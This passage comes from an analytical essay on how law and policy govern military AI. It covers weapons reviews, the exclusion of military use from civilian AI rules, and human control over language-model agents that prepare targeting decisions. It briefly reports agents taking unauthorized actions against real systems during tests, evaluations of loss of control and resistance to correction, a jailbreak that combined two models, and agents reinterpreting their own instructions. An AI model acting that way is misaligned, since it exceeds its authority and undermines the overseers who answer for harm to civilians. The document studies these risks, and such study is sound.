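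The retesting requirement in Directive 3000.09 does not settle the question. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the directive never defines a "substantial" update or specifies how often to re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. Hegseth's 30-day target makes this urgent, because lawyers would have to start a new review every few weeks if every new model counted as a material change, and would never conduct another if none did.

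Goussac and Liivoja observe that buying AI is more like buying a service than buying goods, which fits badly with a single review before purchase. The supplier may also hold most of the performance data, and contracts or trade secrets can keep it from the reviewers. Updates could come even faster in the field. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the friendly side's sensors stop recognising them. The friendly side may then need new software within hours.

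A state could insist on a frozen version, and for target work it probably should, though it would always be a little behind the latest models. Or it could follow Boulanin's advice and set up a validation process that it repeats after every significant update. If the lawyers agreed in advance how much the test results could change before they had to review the model again, "material" would have a measurable meaning, although the tests would still miss any problem nobody thought to test for.

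### Rules on use

Most of the law of war consists of rules on use. Distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan and approve an attack, whatever software they consulted. The harm also arises from use. A paragraph of model output that is harmless in a training exercise can be lethal in a target folder, and only a rule on use can distinguish the two cases.

Gaza is the hard case for relying on system reviews, because a careful staff and a careless one could have the same software and the same paperwork. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review, and that the problem lies in how Israeli forces used them. Blanchard and Bruun explain how such misuse can happen even though a human keeps formal authority over Gospel's recommendations. The system is reportedly geared to producing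 them fast, with little to slow the process before a strike. At worst, the operator passively approves whatever appears, and the decision-support system becomes, in effect, an autonomous weapon.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls for assessments of whether a system is fit for purpose in the conditions in which people are actually using it. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the provision, goes further and proposes new rules under which AI-driven systems should not be "the primary basis for life and death decisions" and states should be open about their AI targeting functions and any harm that results.

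Outsiders can rarely see how a system is used, which weakens all such rules. Whether a recommendation was the "primary basis" for a strike depends partly on an officer's state of mind, and an officer who approved eighty recommendations in one shift may sincerely believe that each was a personal judgment. Logs would help, but the armed force holds them, as in the Minab case. A rule on use therefore tends to work only after the damage is done, and only if the state is willing to investigate itself.

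### One model, four jobs

Suppose a defence ministry licenses one model and runs it on its own servers for four offices, with the same weights for each. The first translates captured documents. The second plans deliveries of fuel and spare parts. The third has the model read intelligence and nominate targets, which an officer approves or rejects. The fourth uses it to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for armed drones.

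| Job | Rule on the model | Article 36 review of the system | Rules on autonomous weapons | Law on attacks (use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Applies | Probably not required, unless the translations feed targeting | Do not apply | Applies if an attack relies on the translation |
| Logistics | Applies | Not required | Do not apply | Rarely relevant |
| Target nomination | Applies | Required on Buchan's test, as a means of warfare; the US reviews only weapons and weapon systems | Do not apply while an officer really chooses the target | Applies in full |
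| Drone tasking | Applies | Required, as part of a weapon system | Directive 3000.09 probably applies; the Geneva definition does if the drones select their own targets | Applies in full |

The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents also cover all four jobs, but they are not binding. The model rule has the same result for every job, so it does not help decide which deserves the most attention. Drone tasking is well covered because the older norms were written with something like it in mind. Target nomination is the worrying case. Rules on autonomous weapons narrowly exclude it, and Article 36 covers it only on a reading that some states do not share. That leaves the law on attacks, which depends on an officer having the time and the inclination to question the list of nominated targets.

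Translation may not stay as safe as it looks. A mistranslated message can put a house on a target list, and the translation office might never learn that its work was used that way. One remedy, following Buchan's example of the network defence software, is to treat a new job as a material change even if the model's weights are unchanged. The ministry would then review each job separately, spend most of its effort on the last two, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model. To do this, it would have to notice when an office started using the model for something new, which would require someone to read the logs of a platform with well over a million users.

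## Why do civilian frontier AI rules leave out military use?

Since 2023, governments have written a second, civilian set of rules for frontier models, through international summits, an EU regulation, a Council of Europe treaty and laws in some US states. Nearly all of them leave out military use, either explicitly or by not mentioning it. They still affect some models that armies use, because they bind the companies that sell them. A commercial model that a ministry buys has therefore already been checked to some extent under civilian rules.

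### The summits and the UN panel

Britain began the summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley declaration covered dangers from frontier models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct a model or shut it down. It contained no commitment about armed forces. In Seoul the following May, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, "including in building biological and chemical weapons", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers were worried about models helping non-state actors get such weapons, and did not address how states might use models in their own wars.

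Developers agreed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish safety frameworks for severe risks, to have people inside and outside the company probe their models for weaknesses, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The commitments make no exception for models sold to armed forces, so a company that supplies them ought to apply its framework to the models it sells them too. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

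France broadened the agenda of the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, from safety to access, jobs and sustainability. Sixty-two states signed the declaration, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had a similar emphasis on access and development. REAIM, the summit on military AI, met in A Coruña the same month, so governments discussed civilian and military AI at separate summits.

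The UN also treats civilian and military AI separately. Its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance both have mandates to focus on non-military uses.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence about general-purpose models. It recommends no policies, so it neither binds armies nor exempts them. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) cites it when warning that rapid progress could intensify competition between major military powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 edition on offensive cyber capability and on behaviour that resists correction. An officer choosing a model would want to know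 about both, but neither would establish whether the model is fit for targeting.

### What the EU AI Act excludes

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most important of the binding texts because it imposes duties on the providers of models as well as of the systems built from them. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a contractor and whether or not anyone has modified the system. Another clause exempts systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes. An American analysis program that sends its results to a NATO headquarters in Belgium would presumably qualify. The amendments that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) approved in June 2026 changed other parts of Article 2 but left the military exclusion unchanged.

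The legislators gave their reasons for excluding military AI from the EU AI Act in *Recital 24*, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law. National security is the sole responsibility of member states under the EU treaties. Defence policy is subject to public international law, which the legislators considered "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used in lethal force and other military activities. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) supports the exclusion on similar grounds, arguing that rules on lethal autonomous weapons should be international rather than regional, but adds that the Act may still affect defence.

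The EU AI Act still affects military agents, mainly through the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2 applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the military exclusion mentions only "AI systems". The same article's research exemptions cover "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters evidently knew how to exempt models. An agent usually counts as a system and also contains a general-purpose model, and the European Commission applies both sets of rules to it. The Act therefore doesn't cover a military agent as a system, but the developer of the commercial model inside it still has duties.

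All providers of general-purpose models must document them. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, to assess and mitigate the dangers, typically by restricting access, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains. A voluntary code of practice directs these providers to four risks by default, which Bruun and colleagues list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed its safety chapter, so the developers of Claude and of the models on GenAI.mil have all accepted that chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer had signed by January 2026.

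An army benefits if the developer has looked for signs that the model evades control. But the code's four default risks do not include the chance that a model will fail to distinguish civilian from military targets, for example by mistaking a school for a barracks, or that it will leave a warning out of an intelligence summary.

### Three cases under the Act

A developer might sell one model to European businesses and to a European army, which builds it into a targeting system. Under Recital 24, the provider of a product sold for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but the army remains free to use it. The developer therefore still has the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the army, which has no duties under the Act, gets a better-documented product. Developers must also give technical documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems,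 under an annex listed by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. It is unclear whether a defence contractor could demand that documentation, since the contractor's own system is outside the Act.

If the developer makes a version only for the army and delivers it as a complete system, such as an assistant connected to a target database, the exclusion clearly applies. The case is harder if the developer delivers only the model's weights, because the exclusion, read literally, does not cover models. But the developer could argue that a model built under contract for one ministry never reaches the EU market, or that Article 2 separately protects member states' powers over national security. A court would probably accept one of these arguments.

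Most army versions are likely to be fine-tuned from commercial models, and the duties on the original model still apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever fine-tunes a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the work uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Few military projects would use close to that much. The Act may therefore require a thorough assessment of the original model but no assessment of the changes. If an army has trained away the model's refusals, the developer's published safety tests were run on a model that behaves differently from the one in service.

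The third case is a military system that a company later sells to the police. The Act then applies in full, and under Recital 24 the force using the system must make sure that it complies, unless it already does. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu, for *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026), that even brief civilian use brings a system under the Act. The police may struggle to ensure compliance, because the developer may have trained the system on classified data that they cannot inspect, or on data collected without consent. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or what assumptions it made.

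A police force might also claim a national security purpose, which would take the system back outside the Act. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, and suggests that the Act's exception may conflict with EU case law. However, the examples that critics give Besliu are mostly surveillance tools such as face recognition, and a language model that also has a documented commercial version would be easier to retest.

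### The Council of Europe convention and the US state laws

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention has two exclusions (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights. National defence is outside its scope. A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but the convention has no provision for doing the same with its army.

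Much of the criticism has been about the convention's national security provision, which Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls a "blanket exemption". Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the convention's principles and obligations were so "fraught with caveats" that they might not be enforceable. The defence exclusion is less of a choice, since the European Commission (2025) attributes it to the Council of Europe's founding statute. The convention's parties are unlikely to discuss the gap much later, since an EU decision published by EU Monitor provides that the Commission should not discuss national security activities at their meetings.

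Leaving out military use deprives armies of a useful testing rule. Where appropriate, parties to the convention must require testing of AI systems before their first use and again "when they are significantly modified". Lawyers reviewing military AI are still trying to define a similar rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", as Schwab and colleagues note, and large developers must publish a safety framework. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so a developer does not have to plan for deaths that the Pentagon lawfully causes with its model. An unlawful strike would not necessarily count either, because the definition covers only a few kinds of event, such as a model giving expert help with a biological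 weapon, committing grave crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. It does not cover an officer approving a bad target on a model's advice.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It does not regulate how armed forces use the developers' models, and a state could hardly do so, since it has no authority over federal forces. Both laws still give a military customer some information about the model it is buying.

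Outside the EU and the United States, even this indirect protection is mostly missing. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. They counted nearly four times as many prohibitions on what someone does with a system as on what a system can do. If such a jurisdiction exempts its military from rules on use, few other rules apply to the model.

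### Is the separation justified?

Sovereignty explains some of these exclusions better than others. The EU and the Council of Europe have little or no authority over national defence, and California has none over the Pentagon. But the governments that met at Bletchley all control their own armed forces and could have discussed military use of AI.

A more general reason is secrecy, since a public incident report could show an enemy what an army's software does and where it fails. That is a good reason not to publish such reports, but a weak reason to exempt military systems from testing, because inspectors with security clearance can examine classified systems. Gambula adds that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are already "de facto mandatory", which may be true but is hard for outsiders to check.

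Leaving out military use may also keep rival states in the talks. China took part in the Bletchley summit, but it seems very unlikely that it would accept an invitation to discuss its own forces' AI. Leaving out military use hasn't been enough to keep the United States involved. It refused to sign the Paris declaration and rejected the UN's Global Dialogue, though neither was about military AI. But including military use might well have driven away other countries.

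The EU legislators' argument about international law is right about decisions to attack, because a product-safety regulator in Brussels has no particular expertise in proportionality. But the argument is much weaker for the model itself. The Geneva talks are about weapons and have so far produced no binding rules, and the law on attacks does not require a developer to test anything. Even Finabel, which brings together the commanders of Europe's land forces, has noticed a problem. It published a report by Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, with "EU Regulation Gap" in its subtitle.

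The best reason to link civilian rules with military norms is that civilian and military users often have the same model, with the same failures. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that agents had taken unauthorized actions against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. There is no reason to expect an agent with this tendency to lose it on a military network. Evaluators do not have to report such findings to the armed forces under the civilian rules discussed here, nor do the armed forces have to request them under the military norms.

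The separation also means that neither set of talks dealt much with commercial products that become military ones. According to Boulanin and colleagues, negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out how civilian AI could be weaponised, because military use was beyond their scope. The talks in Geneva and at REAIM concentrated on AI developed in the military domain.

It is still uncertain how much harm the military exclusion does. No public investigation has traced a wartime failure to the lack of a test that civilian law would have required, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the EU's exclusion covers a model supplied only to an army. But the arguments for treating military use separately mostly concern how armies use models, and they do little to justify leaving the models themselves untested.

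### Attempts to join the two tracks

France made the most visible attempt to address civilian and military AI together. It held a military event alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, where some two dozen countries endorsed a declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons. The declaration was separate from the summit's own statement, and it covered weapons without setting any rules for the models that civilian and military users share.

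The latest opportunity is the "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, proposed on 30 November 2026. It is based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and Burnham wants governments to agree to it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

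Taken literally, the principle of human control would cover an army's targeting agent as well as a bank's chatbot. But the announcement does not mention military use, and neither did Burnham when he presented the four principles to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He was mainly worried about companies that use AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement. Three of the principles largely place demands on developers, and the fourth aims to keep models away from criminals and hostile states. The prime minister presumably did not count the armed forces of G20 members among the "bad actors".

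The British government already handles military AI elsewhere. Asked in October how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, a minister listed the UN resolution on the subject, REAIM and NATO (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). Britain is also expanding its own military AI. In August and September it agreed partnerships with Ukraine and the United States, the first of which will let it train military systems on battlefield data. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness to go with this investment.

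The compact probably won't cover military use, although no treaty text exists yet and the negotiators could still add it. The plan needs both the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out, and a clause on either country's armed forces would make their agreement much less likely. Armies could still benefit if the AI Security Institute's planned standards lead developers to test their models more thoroughly before selling them to anyone. But each army would still decide for itself what human control means once a model is part of a targeting system.

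## Can humans keep control when language-model agents prepare the decision?

When armed forces promise human control, they usually mean that an officer will approve each strike. The Pentagon says its Agent Network will leave target selection to people. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system for Brazil's armed forces that has not yet reached the prototype stage. In that design, agents gather information and present options while people keep "meaningful human control over the highest-impact decisions". But an officer who picks from a list of options depends on whoever or whatever drew it up. If an agent did most of that work, the officer's approval may provide little control.

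### From a plain-language aim to a list of options

Armed forces already use software such as Lattice, a battle-management platform from the US defence company Anduril, to merge feeds from drones, cameras and radar into one picture and recommend actions. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) says there is no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice. In older systems, programmers have to decide in advance what triggers an alert, such as an object crossing a perimeter. If a language model ran the control loop, a commander could give the system a new goal in the middle of an operation, which older systems don't allow.

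This case is invented, but many of its details come from Davidovic's examples. A commander believes a hostage is on one of several trucks. The commander types a request to identify the truck and suggest ways to stop it.

The agent first has to interpret the request. A staff officer might have asked whether "stop" includes shooting at the engine. The agent chooses an interpretation and decides whether to request clarification.

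The agent then lists the sub-goals, which are to find all the trucks, work out who is in them, predict their route and see which friendly forces are close. Planning staff used to write this list and argue about its order. The agent can now reorder it when a new radar track appears.

The agent then directs the sensors. An officer used to decide which drone to send where, weighing this request against everyone else's. Now the agent sends a drone, switches to a thermal camera if the picture is poor, and stops when it has enough data by its own standard.

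The incoming reports conflict. A drone shows four vehicles, a foot patrol has reported "a small convoy", and an intercepted message about fuel implies a different number of trucks. Radar measures one truck at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures it at 38. The agent now judges, as an analyst once would have, whether this is the same truck and whether the mismatch in numbers means anything. Its memory affects the answer. If tree shade altered the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last week, the agent may accept lower confidence today.

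Finally, the agent singles out a truck, because three cameras picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and offers the commander two ways to stop it. A senior staff officer used to choose which options deserved the commander's time, but now the agent selects them and the commander picks one.

People exercised judgment at the beginning, when the commander wrote the request, and at the end. They might have been able to watch the steps in between, but each of those steps could proceed without them.

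### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that four features that make agents useful for this work also take judgment away from people. Initiative lets the agent act without going back to the operator. Interpretation lets it make sense of messy reports, but the agent also interprets its own instructions. If a programmer tells it to consult a human when confidence is low, a language model may determine what "low" means. Goal-directedness lets it break the commander's intention into sub-goals, which can change that intention. Memory can lead it to treat two situations differently even though they look identical to the operator, who then can't easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

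In her terms, "normative and epistemic authority" moves from people to the agent. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and epistemic authority is the right and duty to form the beliefs on which those choices rest.

Humans may still have control when agents prepare the decision, since nobody thinks a person must make every choice. People want human judgment for different reasons, which Davidovic lists as safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. She therefore looks for a minimum that everyone could accept: human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of an outcome. By explanation she means what we would mention first if someone asked why the force hit this target and not that one. Usually that is the data fusion and intelligence analysis. If an agent did both, she concludes,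 human judgment in that part of the kill chain is ineffectual, no matter who gives the final approval.

One of the three objections Davidovic answers is that developers and testers exercise human judgment before anyone deploys the agent, which many governments accept as a form of control. She agrees that this judgment can count as control, but thinks it can also be too remote from the result. An agent that rewrites its sub-goals as it runs may produce a result that neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains.

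Another objection is that people can supervise the agent while it works. She takes this seriously because real supervision would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. But no person could follow so many steps at that speed, so the supervisor would need another AI tool, which would do some interpreting of its own. The human would then be judging whether the supervising tool works rather than whether this is the right truck.

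Davidovic compares a commander who reasons over data that an agent selected to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's incomplete report. She is replying to the most natural objection, that data fusion happens long before a strike and a human still makes the final decision. In her example, the officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. Although the prosecutor wrote and submitted the charges, the main reason an innocent person faced them is what the officer included and left out.

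### Human staffs filter too

The analogy is a good objection to the idea that a signature proves control. But the police officer in it is human, and prosecutors have always depended on the police, just as commanders have always depended on staffs who discard nearly all information before a briefing. If relying on someone else's filtering destroys a commander's judgment, the problem existed long before language models. The argument is incomplete without a reason to think that an agent's filtering is worse than a human's.

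A defender of Davidovic could say that with a human staff, a human judgment still explains the outcome, even if it isn't the commander's. That matters a lot for responsibility, because investigators can question the police officer, and a court can punish an officer who hid the video. It matters less for safety, because tired analysts also overlook alibis. If an agent overlooked fewer, civilians would be safer even though no person had made the judgment. So whether replacing the staff with agents is acceptable depends on which of her four purposes one cares about most, and her single minimum standard obscures this.

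Some differences between agents and human staffs do affect safety, though. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system that assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different timelines. Human planners could have noticed this when they talked to each other, but the software has replaced those conversations. Systems built on the same model can also fail together for the same reason. Human staffs have shared blind spots too, but two headquarters seldom rely on the same person's analysis.

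*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how a model given a narrow task may leave out dangers it would otherwise have reported. An agent looking for a truck might not mention the school bus beside it. People also overlook things when they concentrate, so it is hard to say whether a person or a model would do better. But a human analyst who noticed the bus would probably understand, without being told, that the commander would want to know.

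Supporters of military AI used to expect that it would increase the need for people. In 2020, Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* distinguished prediction, which machines were making easier, from judgment about what matters, and said soldiers would still have to choose what data to gather, what to predict and what to decide. This expectation was reasonable for a classifier. But an agent that directs its own sensors takes over the choice of what data to gather, and one that sets its own sub-goals takes over much of the choice of what to predict.

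Legal judgment depends on technical detail. An officer can't weigh the expected harm to civilians without knowing who is in the building, and the agent may have determined that several steps earlier. This is a problem for the newer hope that people will hand such detail to software and spend their time on higher-level matters such as compliance with the law, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says would happen "in a perfect world".

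People probably keep or lose their judgment by degrees. Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes agency as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum, with the balance depending on the practice. On that view, Davidovic describes the end where people have the least agency, and an agent that merges two radar tracks and flags the conflict for an analyst is far from that end.

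### What testing can establish

If tests showed that an agent filtered information well, it would matter less for safety that no person did the filtering. Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current testing methods can support. They extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

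Their standard is the assurance case, a structured justification for relying on a system. It consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that testers have observed, and an argument for why test results support a claim about the system in service. For the agent that looks for trucks, the claim might be that it names the wrong truck in fewer than one case in a hundred, and the evidence might be a thousand runs in exercises. The argument would need to include reasons to think that a real convoy that an enemy wants to hide resembles those exercises closely enough for the results to support the claim.

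Richard and colleagues think the weak point for agents is the argument linking test results to the claim. The claim may be clear and the results genuine, but established methods rely on eight assumptions about the system being tested, and all eight are weaker for agents.

| What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each | The agent builds new sequences of actions as it works |
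| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent picks its own sources |
| The connected tools and platforms are fixed | Tools and subagents can join after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour while the software version stays the same |
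| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its goals as the situation changes |
| Tested parts remain a reliable guide once someone joins them together | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
| An operator understands the system and can intervene in time | Speed, opacity and delegation make this harder |

Two of their invented scenarios illustrate this. In one, an agent that allocates forces proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A standard method would class both moves as reassignments and test only one. In the other scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships, and an officer coming on watch inherits it. The picture mixes what sensors observed with what the agent inferred, and the officer can't tell which is which. The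 software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

Combining agents creates further problems. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Those models weren't part of a military system, but certifying each one separately would have done little to establish that the pair was safe.

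An agent can also be unreliable over a long chain of steps even when each step is reliable. If an agent needs fifty steps to answer a request, and each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so about four requests in ten would involve at least one error.

Real steps aren't independent, as Richard and colleagues stress, so 60% is not a forecast. If each step still succeeded 99% of the time overall, the chance of an error-free run could be anywhere from 50%, if no run had more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same few runs. It would fall below 50% only if the steps were less than 99% reliable in service. Many errors are harmless, however, and a good agent catches some of its own. Testers have to run the whole chain many times to learn which of these effects dominates.

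Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims, such as that an agent is safe for command and control. They think narrower claims could be supported if the methods mature. An armed force might show that an agent is reliable in one defined role and setting. The idea comes from driverless cars, whose makers declare the roads, weather and speeds the car is designed for, though no enemy is trying to push the car outside those limits. Testers might show that they can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine. Fixed software rules could check the most consequential actions before the agent takes them, and testers could run the agent repeatedly to measure how much its behaviour normally varies.

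Even these claims would need renewing, because some evidence only appears once an agent is in service. Approval to field an agent would therefore need to have an expiry date and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, give it some of the same inputs as the fielded agent, and check how far the fielded agent's behavior has drifted from the copy's.

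Automated graders are appealing because the records are so long, but the graders need testing too. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, so their findings about agents are mostly inferences from how agents and test methods work. Classified programmes may have better methods. The researchers also left one of the eight assumptions, that an operator can supervise the system, largely for others to assess. This is unfortunate, because the promise of human control depends most directly on that assumption.

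### Do officers defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It can lead someone to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

Both have had fatal results in war. In Iraq in 2003, crews of Patriot missile batteries trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft, as Talbert (2026) recounts in *The Triage Trap*. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

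Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public who were of similar age and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser supposedly was.

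Kahn and colleagues counted any failure to switch answers after correct advice as rejection. By that measure, both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 44% of trials for the cadets and 45% for the public. The number of trials suggests that this included people whose first answer already matched the advice, so these rates are probably a poor measure of distrust.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. They built a replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. There was no sign of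 automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that legal scholars have repeated the fear of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without much evidence.

A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether people in the study had behaved differently because they knew that researchers were watching. This is a fair concern, but one of the best-known examples of hasty approval is also in doubt. Press reports said that operators of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

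Still, neither experiment tested the situation that worries Davidovic. Both gave people a visible recommendation and asked whether they would accept it, and Kahn and colleagues say they could not measure errors of omission. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the term "triage trap" for cases in which the alternatives never reach the commander. A sceptical officer can reject the truck that the agent named but can't choose one that the agent left out. Talbert blames software less than institutions that reward speed, and a hurried human staff could also leave out alternatives.

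Evidence from civilian work is more worrying. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks didn't catch. People readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. In earlier interviews, one user had admitted to not looking at much of what an agent did "unless it is not working".

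An agent's intelligence summary is more like that code than like a picture of an aircraft. It looks complete and plausible, and no test fails if it leaves out a report. Officers deciding whether to kill people would presumably take more care than volunteers writing Python, but effort also affects how much people check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

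Supervisors may get worse at overseeing agents the longer they do it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention and gradually lose the skills they would need to catch a mistake. They draw on decades of research on automation, but much of their evidence about agents comes from programmers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of officers who have used a targeting agent for a year.

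### How much time does a reviewer have?

In the automation research that Richard and colleagues reviewed, the time available is one of the best predictors of whether a supervisor can successfully take over. Suppose an armed force wants to strike a thousand targets in 24 hours, roughly the American pace on the first day of the war with Iran. It keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which would take thirty people working eight-hour shifts. That provides 14,400 minutes of reviewers' time, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people have to check each target separately, each reviewer has 7.2 minutes per target. Breaks, briefings and difficult cases would reduce this time, while work done before the first day would add to it.

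With 14 minutes instead of 20 seconds, a reviewer could read the file, look at a recent image and ask a question. But 14 minutes is probably too short to search the original intelligence for something the agent left out, and a reviewer who doesn't suspect an omission has no reason to try.

Militaries also choose the pace. Shereshevsky imagines a system that produces fifty targets a day, where a human process might have found a hundred in a year. At fifty a day, the same ten reviewers would have almost five hours for each target. But Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that such systems could enormously increase destruction even if every approval were careful and lawful. The law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. The two argue that target-producing systems remove this limit.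 Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky admits that a determined army might cause as much destruction without such systems.

### Ban the agents or rethink human control?

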